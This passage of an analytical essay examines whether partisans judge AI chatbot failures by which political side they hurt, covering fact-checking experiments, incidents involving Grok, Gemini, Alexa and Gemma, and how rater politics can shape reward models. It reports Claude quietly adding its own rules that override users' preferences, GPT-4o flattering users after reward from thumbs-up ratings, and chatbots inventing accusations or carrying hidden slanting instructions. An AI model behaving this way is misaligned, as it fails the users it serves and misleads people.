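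He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, made the slant easier to see. They built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning views, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and views. Participants saw examples of each bot's sources, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left-leaning bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one, and most correctly perceived each bot's leaning.

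In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then checked four with one bot and four with the other, and rated the headlines again. Trust in a headline rose by an average of 0.93 points when a bot correctly called it true, and fell by 0.78 when a bot correctly called it false. The bot's politics made almost no difference to these changes, except for true headlines whose politics were far from the participant's own. Trust in these rose less when the bot also seemed politically distant than when it seemed more moderate. There was no such effect for false headlines.

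The bots also made mistakes, which are the closest any of these studies comes to a real AI failure. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. When a bot wrongly called a false headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.45 points. On average, trust moved in the wrong direction even though participants could ask the bot as many questions as they liked.

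In the second experiment, 293 people chose which bot to use. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. Politics seems to have influenced which bot people consulted much more than whether they believed it. This fits the traffic on X, and it could affect who reports failures. If a slanted chatbot's errors mostly hurt the other side, its users, who are best placed to notice them, also have the least reason to complain.

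### Why the results differ

DiGiuseppe and Robison's results seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues. Participants in both studies had reason to think that a chatbot leaned against them, but this made much difference only in DiGiuseppe and Robison's. The most likely reason is that their participants read an explicit accusation of bias just before they used the chatbot, while participants in He and colleagues' fact-checking experiments saw a list of news outlets and drew their own conclusions. An accusation implies both that the chatbot is biased and that the bias should bother people.

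The tasks were different too. A headline about a specific event is easier to check than a belief about trade or taxes, and the fact-checking bots normally cited several sources, including professional fact-checkers when possible. Kim's finding that partisans accept unwelcome evidence when nothing provokes their emotions is consistent with this explanation. Unlike Grok, whose name was enough to divide people, the bots also had no history.

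The size of the double standard may therefore depend on the incident. It may be close to zero when the chatbot is unfamiliar and there is no commentary, but could be large when the owner is famous and a senator calls the error deliberate. That fits the view that political leaders cause much of the conflict, although the accusation did not come from a politician in any of these experiments.

Jungherr and colleagues, DiGiuseppe and Robison, Fisher and colleagues, and He and colleagues all recruited their experimental participants through Prolific, an online panel whose members take part in research for pay. This is a weakness because these people are probably more used to chatbots than the average voter, and perhaps less easily outraged by them.

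### The missing experiment

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people were less outraged by biased decisions when an algorithm made them than when a person did. The study did not vary which political side was harmed. But if algorithms provoke less outrage overall, partisan differences in outrage may also be smaller for AI than in the experiments on human wrongdoers.

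A direct test would randomly assign each respondent, Democrat or Republican, to read one of two versions of the bribe story that differ only in the senator's party. The senator should be fictional, so that nobody has an opinion of him. The story should state that the bribe never happened and leave the chatbot unnamed. Respondents would rate their condemnation of the failure from 0 to 10, then choose a consequence for the company, from a correction to a fine of a size they set. They should identify the senator's party only at the end, since asking earlier would reveal the study's purpose.

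The number of people needed in each cell, *n*, depends on the smallest double standard worth detecting, *d*, in standard deviations:

n = (2.8 / d)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes 196 people per cell, or 784 in all. Detecting 0.1 standard deviations takes 784 people per cell, or 3,136 in all. Answering questions about a single party, or about which party has the larger double standard, takes more people because those estimates don't average over all four cells in the same way.

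| What the experiment should detect | People per cell for 0.2 | People per cell for 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average double standard of the two parties | 196 | 784 |
| Double standard within one party | 392 | 1,568 |
| Difference between the parties' double standards | 784 | 3,136 |

A sample of 784 people per cell would be better than one of 196. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.17 in the fake-video experiment would take about 270 people per cell. A finding of no double standard is also informative only if the estimate is precise. With 196 people per cell, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.14 standard deviations either way, which is too wide to rule out a modest bias. With 784, it extends 0.07.

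Inattention would further increase the sample size needed. If one respondent in five missed the senator's party, a true effect of 0.2 would look like 0.16, and detecting it would take 306 people per cell. This may not be a serious problem, since more than 90% of partisans in the fake-video experiment correctly recalled which party the text had blamed.

To separate overreaction from underreaction, researchers could add a senator with no stated party, but this would require even more people. If each accounted for half of a 0.2 gap, the study would have to detect effects of 0.1, which would take 784 people in each of the six cells, or 4,704 in all. Researchers could then repeat the test with the AI system named as Grok or ChatGPT, or with a party leader's angry statement below the story, to see whether either change widens the gap.

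These experiments would not be expensive. DiGiuseppe and Robison paid participants $12 to $13 an hour, and at that rate, paying 3,136 people to take a five-minute survey would cost a little over $3,000.

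## How the two parties reacted to real AI incidents

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but AI systems have publicly slighted or slandered people on both sides since at least 2023. Real failures never differ only in the target's party, so the best evidence comes from pairs of failures that are otherwise similar. Pairs are more useful when the same politician or commentator reacted to both failures, because a difference between the two reactions can't come from one set of critics being stricter in general.

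### Answers that favored one candidate

In early February 2023, a screenshot circulated that showed ChatGPT declining to write an admiring poem about Donald Trump but writing one about Joe Biden. Conservatives presented it as proof of political bias, and Elon Musk called it "a serious concern." Sam Altman conceded almost immediately that ChatGPT had shortcomings around bias. Democratic politicians seem to have said little about the incident.

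In a similar incident two months before the 2024 presidential election, Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, gave users reasons to vote for Kamala Harris, but when they asked for reasons to vote for Trump, it replied that it could not promote a candidate. Trump's campaign accused big technology companies of interfering in the election. Amazon called the difference an error and said the company had quickly fixed it.

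The closest cases in the other direction involve Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) describes how users asked Grok in February 2025 who spread the most misinformation and had it show its reasoning. Grok's response mentioned an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer confirmed that an employee had made such a change, said Musk was not involved, and reversed it. In July, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Fortune (2025) links that answer to new instructions to assume some media information was biased.

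The February instruction was arguably worse than Alexa's answers, because someone had deliberately written Trump's name into it. Yet the complaints about it came mostly from users and journalists, while a presidential campaign protested about Alexa. This could mean that Republicans are quicker to object when an AI's output favors the other side. But the Alexa incident, unlike the Grok one, happened close to an election, and far more people had an Alexa device at home than had read Grok's reasoning.

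### Racial themes that nobody asked for

Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok both brought up race when users had not asked about it, each because of instructions from the company or an employee. The two incidents are therefore one of the closest available pairs for comparing how the parties reacted.

In February 2024, users who asked Gemini for pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers or the American Founding Fathers received images of Black and Asian people. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but hadn't made an exception for historical images. Conservatives said Google was erasing white people from the past, and Musk attacked the company's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming." Google's defenders often said it had overcorrected for racial bias, but few people defended the images themselves, and showing people of color as Nazis offended many on the left too. Google stopped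 Gemini from generating pictures of people within days, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable."

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. One user who asked it to check a report of a pitcher's pay got a reply that never mentioned baseball. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's instructions. As Czopek points out, there is no evidence that South Africa has organized killings of white farmers, but Musk and Trump were promoting the genocide claim at the time.

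Musk harshly condemned Gemini's images and owned the company responsible for Grok, so his reactions are better evidence of business interests than of partisanship. Other Republicans could attack Gemini's images without political risk, but calling Grok's replies a scandal would have meant calling a claim by Trump false. Republicans appear to have reacted less to Grok, and they may have been taking a cue from Trump rather than working out which side the failure hurt.

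The two failures also differ in ways unrelated to party. Google's tuning was company policy that went wrong, while xAI said that a single person had broken its rules. Readers who believed xAI's explanation had a reason to blame Google more, but xAI had also blamed a lone employee in February, which gave those who noticed a reason to doubt the explanation.

### Grok's praise of Hitler

Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." On July 8, Grok posted that people with surnames like Steinberg repeatedly appeared in "extreme leftist activism." When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler and described camps and stripping people of their rights as effective. The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts."

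Grok's insult was aimed mainly at Jews, but it also linked them to the left. Some of its other posts that week described raping particular X users, including Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer who had run for office as a Democrat. People had reason to object regardless of party, but Democrats had more personal reasons for anger than Republicans did.

Members of Congress responded within three days. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), published by Congressman Gottheimer's office, announced a letter to Musk from House members on July 11. Democrats Josh Gottheimer and Tom Suozzi led it with one Republican, Don Bacon of Nebraska. In a second letter, dated July 21 and published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), 14 senators and two House members called xAI's failure to prevent hate speech "reckless, unacceptable, and antisemitic." They also asked whether xAI planned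 any version of Grok in which antisemitic comments would count as a feature and not a bug.

Other letters went to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth because the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI days after the posts. The table shows the signers by party. Its count for the first letter is based on the names listed in Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025), and its last row comes from Clifford's *Grok Bot Usage By Defense Department Queried By Senate Democrats* (2026).

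| Letter | Sent to | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House members, July 11, 2025 | Musk | 18 | 1 |
| Senators and House members, July 21, 2025 | Musk | 14 | 2 |
| Jewish House Democrats, July 2025 | Hegseth | All signers | 0 |
| Senators, February 2026 | Hegseth | 6 | 0 |

Thirty-one Democrats and three Republicans signed at least one of the two letters to Musk, counting Dan Goldman, a Democrat who signed both, only once. They made up about 12% of the Democrats then in Congress and 1% of the Republicans. This gap may reflect whom the organizers asked rather than who was willing to sign. If they had asked 100 Democrats and 10 Republicans, for instance, about 30% of those asked in each party would have signed. Roughly seven in eight Democrats signed neither letter, so not signing is poor evidence that a member excused Grok.

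The three Republicans who criticized Musk were already active in fighting antisemitism. Bacon helped lead a bipartisan House task force on antisemitism, James Lankford led its Senate counterpart with the Democrat Jacky Rosen, and Chris Smith had worked on the subject for decades. "We cannot be bystanders when it comes to antisemitism," Bacon wrote, according to News From The States. Their commitment to the issue seems to have outweighed any reluctance to criticize a company whose owner had spent heavily to elect Trump, so they shouldn't be treated as typical of their party.

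The July 21 letter lists antisemitic posts from May and July but does not mention that Grok had called electing Democrats detrimental. Democrats who cared only about harm to their own side would presumably have brought that up. But the omission may also have been tactical, since they needed Lankford and Smith to sign, and a complaint about their own party would have looked petty beside praise for Hitler.

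Cooperation continued for a while. Jewish Insider reported that Suozzi said he was "encouraged" by the thoroughness of xAI's reply to the House letter, but warned that companies had to stay vigilant against bigoted output. The letters to Hegseth were more adversarial. Jewish House Democrats warned him about relying on "a compromised product subject to the whims of an unaccountable CEO," according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). No Republican signed, but these lawmakers were criticizing a Trump administration decision as well as a chatbot, and members of a president's party rarely sign such letters on any subject.

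Conservative media covered the posts. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Confront Musk Over Grok's Antisemitic Language* (2025) reported the second letter and named its Republican signers. Improve the News' *Grok AI Chatbot Generates Antisemitic Content, Posts Deleted* (2025) summarizes the typical argument on each side. In its summary, the right argues that no one condones the antisemitism but that xAI's quick fix matters more, since "woke ideology" controls other chatbots, while the left argues that Grok had become a vehicle for Musk's own prejudices. An aggregator's paraphrase is weaker evidence than a direct quotation from a named person. If it is accurate, though, both sides condemned the posts but disagreed about their cause, as one would expect if people judge the source more than the target.

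Some Democrats accused conservatives of a partisan double standard on AI misbehavior. In a July 2025 letter to AI companies, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote of conservatives' "selective outrage" and said they had stayed silent about Grok. He compared this to their complaints about social media, and cited the study of Community Notes by Renault, Mosleh and Rand as evidence that those complaints ignored real differences in behavior. Markey's Grok example came from May, before the Hitler posts, so the three Republicans who later spoke up don't directly refute him. But most politicians of both parties say nothing about most AI failures, so it is hard to infer a double standard from silence.

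### False claims about politicians

In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google about its Gemma model. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had invented a state trooper who had accused her and supplied links that did not support the claim. Blackburn called this defamation, not a harmless hallucination (the industry's word for a model's inventions). She connected her case to that of Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who was suing Google over false accusations. Google withdrew Gemma from its public testing site within days. No prominent Democrat seems to have joined her complaint, but it's unclear whether she asked any to.

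There is no well-known case of a chatbot inventing a similar crime by a Democratic senator. The nearest match with a Democratic target came in the summer of 2024, after Biden left the presidential race. Grok falsely told users that the ballot deadline had passed in several states, implying that Harris could not replace him there. Five secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in most states, wrote to Musk in August. Four were Democrats, and the fifth, Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania, was a Republican but had been appointed by a Democratic governor.

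In both cases, the people who complained had a direct stake in the error. Blackburn was defending her own name, and the secretaries of state were responsible for telling voters how to cast a ballot. So their reactions are weak evidence about whether ordinary partisans care more about errors that hurt their own side. The errors also differ in severity. An invented rape accusation can ruin a person. Anyone can look up a ballot deadline, but the false one could have misled many more people.

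Cases with no partisan target help show what a normal reaction looks like. In 2023, the Australian mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he had actually reported the bribery. In 2025, a Norwegian man complained to regulators that ChatGPT had falsely said he murdered two of his children. Neither case became a political controversy in the United States. This suggests that a false accusation draws political attention mainly when it fits a dispute that politicians already care about, although American politicians might have reacted differently to an American victim. The cases also weaken Blackburn's claim of a pattern against conservatives, because models evidently also falsely accuse people with no connection to American politics of crimes.

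### Sexualized images

Reactions crossed party lines most clearly in January 2026, when X users had Grok edit photographs of women, and in some reported cases apparent children, to make them look undressed. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had sponsored the Take It Down Act, said the images should come down but also welcomed X's promise to deal with them. Later that month, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI.

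The Democrats asked for a heavier punishment than Cruz did, but they agreed with him that Grok had done something wrong. Partisans also agreed more on the judgment than on the remedy when Appel, Pan and Roberts asked them about false headlines. In the Grok case, the victims were mostly private people with no known politics, so there was little room for bias based on the victims' politics.

Few polls cover a single AI incident, and the best available one is British. YouGov found that 96% of Britons thought companies should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of children, and 87% said the same about adults. Views of Musk had hardly changed since the previous September, with 13% of Britons favorable and 73% unfavorable. In experiments by Jungherr and colleagues, people likewise disapproved of fake campaign videos without thinking much worse of the party behind them. But Musk was already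 so unpopular in Britain that his rating had little room to fall, and YouGov did not break down the answers by party.

### Vance's speech and the exception for Musk

On December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance spoke at Samford University in Alabama about how Republicans should respond to their losses in the midterm elections. Part of the speech concerned AI, which the Trump administration now prefers to call "SI," for superintelligence. The webindia123 article *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) quotes that part at length.

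Vance said that the creators of virtually every powerful AI model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk," were "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics." He said they would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat, and every response" unless they had to answer to the American people. He called this a threat to free speech that people worried about losing their jobs to robots were overlooking. According to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, he also warned that without new legislation, the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in the country's history.

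His one example was that Claude, Anthropic's model, had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen notes that news outlets repeated this without further detail, so it is hard to say what happened. But users had made similar complaints about Claude a few days earlier. The founder of a dating company wrote that Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone (Gizmodo, *Anthropic, Seen by Users as 'Sabotaging' Work, Argues It's Just 'Overcaution'*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Claude sometimes becomes too attached to rules it makes for itself during long tasks, and that nobody had trained it to sabotage work.

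If the security system was a case of the same problem, Vance was right that something had gone wrong. A homeowner who wants a description of a burglar should get one, and a model that quietly removes a feature has failed, whatever the reason. But Vance blamed the developers' politics, choosing a grievance his party already held. Many of the users who complained to Anthropic that week explained the same kind of failure differently. They were building their own AI systems and suspected the company of hobbling its competitors.

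Parker Molloy, a progressive media critic, responded to Vance on December 3 in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, which The New Republic republished two days later as *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*. She objected that Vance made an exception for Musk, "the one guy who's been caught doing it." If the danger is that owners will put their politics into a model's answers, there is more evidence against Musk than against any other owner.

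There is considerable evidence that Musk influenced Grok's answers. Brookings recounts his promise to fix its answer about threats to Western civilization. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarizes a New York Times test of successive versions of Grok, which used questions from an ideology survey. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, so Musk had less control over Grok than he or his critics might suppose.

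Vance had earlier praised Grok in a November 2025 conversation with the Fox News host Sean Hannity, four months after the chatbot praised Hitler. He called himself "a Grok guy" and described it as the "least woke" AI, according to NDTV's *I'm A Grok Guy*. He said he judged a model by whether it gave an objective answer or a woke one. Yet he called another chatbot a threat to free speech over an obscure incident with a security system, while recommending Grok despite its notorious one. Of all the comparisons here, this one comes closest to showing a personal double standard, but Vance was judging the companies by their owners' politics, not by whom their chatbots had targeted.

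Conservatives could reply that Vance, taken literally, exempted Musk only from the charge of being secular and progressive, and Musk is clearly not a progressive. But Vance then said that "they" would embed their worldview in every answer, so a listener would have thought that Musk's model was exempt from that danger too and was the safe one.

A better defense is based on the models' answers. *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) gives the full figures from the Post's June test.

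| Model's company | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both | Left minus right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 points |
| Anthropic | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 points |
| xAI | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 points |
| Google | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 points |

On this measure, Grok and Google's model both leaned left by only 7 points, but Google's gave one-sided answers far less often (7% of the time, against 73% for Grok). A conservative can argue that Musk deserves an exception because his interventions offset a bias in the technology instead of adding one. If balance is the standard, though, Vance should have made an exception for Google first. Google's results also contradict Vance's claim that developers' views will appear in every response.

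Few conservatives seem to have taken up Molloy's point directly. *Biased Bots* (Olson, 2026) quotes Larry Ward, who runs a technology firm and agrees with Vance. Ward says that AI "came to life during peak woke" and absorbed the politics of its Silicon Valley programmers. He wants companies to draw on a wider variety of sources and viewpoints. That principle would apply equally to Musk, whom Ward doesn't mention. Vance's speech did divide conservatives, though not obviously over AI. One critic quoted in *Vance Speech at Christian University Draws Mixed Reactions From Conservatives* (Matthews, 2026) compared Vance to the progressive senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren.

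Molloy's argument also has a gap, because the fact that Vance excused Musk does not show that the other companies are neutral. The Post's figures suggest that OpenAI's model, at least, is not.

### Why these cases cannot prove a double standard

In most of the well-known incidents, the target and the source changed together. OpenAI, Amazon and Google, which many conservatives regard as liberal companies, made the models that slighted Trump, Blackburn and white historical figures. Musk's company made the one that slighted Democrats. Suppose that a person's condemnation of a failure is

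condemnation = *a* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *S*

where *T* is 1 if the failure hurts the person's own side and 0 otherwise, and *S* is 1 if the company seems to belong to the other side and 0 otherwise. The double standard about targets is *b*. But if *T* and *S* are always both 1 or both 0, the cases reveal only the sum of *b* and *c*. A Republican who condemns Gemma's falsehood two points more than Grok's might care entirely about the victim (*b* = 2, *c* = 0) or entirely about the company (*b* = 0, *c* = 2), and her reactions would look the same.

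Cases in which a company's AI embarrasses the party the company supposedly favors would help show whether politicians react to the AI's target or to its maker. There is at least one such case. In February 2025, according to a headline from The Verge that Czopek cites, Musk's chatbot Grok said that he and Trump deserved the death penalty. That is a much more serious insult than Alexa's refusal to list reasons for supporting Trump, yet Republicans do not seem to have protested to a comparable degree. This suggests that Republican politicians react largely to who made the model, but it is only one case, and far fewer people heard about it.

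The incidents differ just as much in severity and intent. Grok's praise for Hitler was worse than ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem, so Democrats who condemned Grok more were not necessarily favoring anyone. Intent is harder to judge because nearly everything the public knows about it comes from the companies. xAI blamed rogue employees and manipulative users, while Amazon blamed an error.

People also can't condemn a failure they never hear about. Semblen, which tracks coverage, found that 3 of 13 right-leaning sites, 1 of 18 left-leaning sites, and 10 of 37 national outlets had covered Vance's speech. A Democrat who relied on left-leaning sites might not have known about the Claude example, in which case her silence wouldn't be evidence about her principles.

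Finally, the meaning of a protest depends on which party holds power. When Grok failed in 2025, Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and the administration was buying Grok for federal use. At a Senate hearing, Senator Rosen pressed Michael Kratsios, a White House official, for assurances that agencies would not use AI that spreads antisemitism, according to her office's *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*. As a Democrat, she had both a principled and an electoral reason to ask. Republicans lacked that electoral reason with Grok, but they had it with Gemini in 2024, when a Democrat was president. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so their committees will be able to investigate failures that hurt either party. Which failures they pursue will be a better test of their consistency than their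 letters were.

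## How partisan ratings change what a model is trained to do

Companies train chatbots on ratings from users and paid workers. If people rate answers partly by which political side the answers hurt, the model can learn their double standard without anyone making a decision about politics. A politician's letter, by contrast, changes a chatbot only if someone at the company decides to act on it.

### From a click to a changed model

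Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a joke about a Republican senator. The model writes two answers, a joke at the senator's expense and a polite refusal, and a user or paid rater picks the better one. This choice is a *pairwise rating*. A thumbs-down gives the company less information because it judges one answer without comparing it to another.

The company collects many ratings and uses them to train a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes the usual way to connect scores with choices, a formula from 1952 called the Bradley-Terry model. If *r* is the score of an answer, then

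P(joke beats refusal) = exp(*r*_joke) / (exp(*r*_joke) + exp(*r*_refusal))

Only the difference between the two scores matters, and rearranging the formula gives it directly:

*r*_joke − *r*_refusal = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters choose the joke half the time, the difference in scores is zero. If they choose it more often, the joke scores higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. If raters instead give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a company can train a model to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up and use that likelihood as the score.

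The company then has the chatbot answer prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training normally penalizes the chatbot for drifting too far from its original version, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses β for the strength of this penalty. The best possible result under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

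A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) shows in its derivation that DPO starts from the same best possible result as the older method, so the mix of raters still matters.

### How the mix of raters can reverse the lesson

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Democrats prefer the joke about the Republican senator to the refusal 60% of the time, and Republicans prefer it 20% of the time. If 70% of raters are Democrats, the joke wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of comparisons. If 90% are Democrats, it wins 56%. Now suppose the parties' preferences are exactly reversed for a joke about a Democratic senator.

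| Democrats among raters | Joke about the Republican wins | Score difference | Joke about the Democrat wins | Score difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 48% | −0.08 | 32% | −0.75 |
| 90% | 56% | +0.24 | 24% | −1.15 |

If 70% of the raters are Democrats, refusing to joke about a senator scores higher whichever party the senator belongs to. Once Democrats pass 75%, joking about the Republican senator scores higher than refusing. At 90%, the chatbot therefore learns to joke about Republicans and refuse jokes about Democrats, even though no rater has changed their mind and no engineer has written a rule about parties. ChatGPT once behaved similarly when it wrote a poem for Biden but not for Trump.

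Training can also turn a slim majority of raters' choices into a strong tendency in the chatbot's responses. Suppose the original chatbot jokes about the Republican half the time and β is 0.1. With a score difference of −0.08, the trained chatbot would joke 31% of the time. With a difference of +0.24, it would joke 92% of the time, although only 56% of the raters' choices favored the joke.

Real training is more complicated, because one reward model learns from many kinds of prompts and may apply what it learned about one to another. These numbers are also probably more partisan than those from ordinary political questions, since both parties clearly prefer answers without a slant. The mix of raters matters most when an answer helps or hurts one side, because that is where the parties' choices differ.

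### How the raters become lopsided

One cause is that the parties use different chatbots. On X, for example, Republicans are more likely to ask Grok for a fact-check, and Democrats are more likely to ask Perplexity. If a company trains on its own users' ratings and 70% of those users are Republicans, the results in the table reverse: the joke about the Democrat wins 48% of the time and the joke about the Republican wins 32%. Users who dislike the result may leave, which would make the remaining raters even more one-sided. This last step is a guess, but it would require only a few users to switch apps.

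Companies can avoid this by paying raters, but paid pools can also lean to one side politically. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues screened online workers to get a politically diverse group, yet 59% were liberal and 29% were conservative.

Few users rate a chatbot's answers, and those who do are unusual. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chatbot for software developers, over nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%). *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzes thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that the people who give them are self-selected and may rate mostly the best and worst answers.

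Neither study reports the raters' politics, but even a small difference in how often each party's supporters rate answers could change which answers win. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users are Democrats, and Democrats rate 0.8% of answers while Republicans rate 0.4%. Democrats would then supply 82% of the ratings, and the joke about the Republican would win 53% of the time instead of 48%. If a party's supporters gave up on a chatbot, they would lose influence over it in the same way.

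People also differ in how they rate the same thing. *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022), by Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand, studied early users of Community Notes, X's system for correcting posts, then called Birdwatch. According to Indicator's summary, users rated people from the other party more negatively than people from their own. The rater's party stood out as a factor even compared with features that should affect ratings, such as how many sources a note cited. Allen, Martel and Rand add that this does not necessarily stop the system from finding misleading posts. A user looking for the other party's errors may find real ones, and the only errors she will overlook are her own party's.

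Companies use people's judgments of toxic speech to teach models what to avoid, and Sap and colleagues found that such judgments differ by politics. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts. More conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44). One of these posts asked why there is no white history month. But conservatives rated posts in African American English as more toxic, so they weren't more tolerant of all the posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Political leaning no longer clearly predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts, but raters' racist beliefs still did, so the political differences in the first study may partly reflect other attitudes.

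Newer studies have trained models on each side's ratings to see whether the difference carries over. For *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), people labeled comments on news about LGBTQ+ topics as positive or negative toward that community. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either did with Republicans. Models trained separately on each group's labels showed the same pattern, though the models agreed with one another more than the people had.

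Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly on how toxic the answers were, but conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained two versions of each of seven language models, one on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and one on conservatives'. The liberal versions scored about five percentage points higher than the conservative versions on emotional awareness and no differently on toxicity.

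Five points is a modest effect, given that the comparison is between separate groups of liberal and conservative raters and a real pool would mix them. Raters on the same side also disagreed a great deal. Agreement on toxicity was only 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a measure where 1 means everyone agrees. Politics is one of many reasons people rate differently, and on most prompts it is probably not the biggest.

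### Political lean in reward models and their data

If left-leaning raters made chatbots lean left, the reward models should lean left too. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for this lean in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using 13,855 pairs of statements, one from the left and one from the right on the same topic. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

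Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only on true and false statements about subjects such as science and everyday common sense, after removing the few political examples. These models favored left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases. The ratings didn't reflect anyone's political preferences, so raters can't be the whole explanation for the lean. It was strong on climate, energy and labor unions, but reversed on taxes. Reward models may bring associations from the language models they are built on, which fits the conclusion of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

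*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. The model's preference data contained 4.46 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with fewer than 2 in its much larger pretraining data (the text a model first learns language from). But political documents of either kind made up only 2.3% of the preference data. The surplus also doesn't show that left-leaning answers were preferred, because preference data contains rejected answers as well as chosen ones.

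Researchers disagree about when the lean arises. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 took the same political positions before preference training as after it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three other families of models before and after they were trained to be chatbots, and concluded that this later training, not pretraining, produces most of the partisan pattern. The studies used different models and questions. The earlier lean is also hard to measure, because models that haven't yet learned to follow instructions answer surveys erratically. If Ceron and colleagues are right, balancing the raters would leave much of the lean in place.

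Elle compared the scores that seven reward models gave to survey answers with how Americans had answered, and the results don't fit a simple left lean. The models' scores matched the answers of less-educated Southerners best, and they matched people with extreme political views less well than they matched most other groups. The models also ranked the political parties in a similar order (a correlation of 0.83 between models), so switching reward models may not change whose opinions a chatbot learns to favor.

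Reward models can also exaggerate small quirks in what people choose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how strongly features such as an answer's length correlate with preferences. The correlation was 0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models rewarded features that people slightly disliked. If one party's favorite phrases happened to appear more often in the answers raters preferred, a reward model could learn to reward the phrases themselves.

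### When approval misled OpenAI

The best-documented case of user ratings making a widely used chatbot worse was not partisan. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

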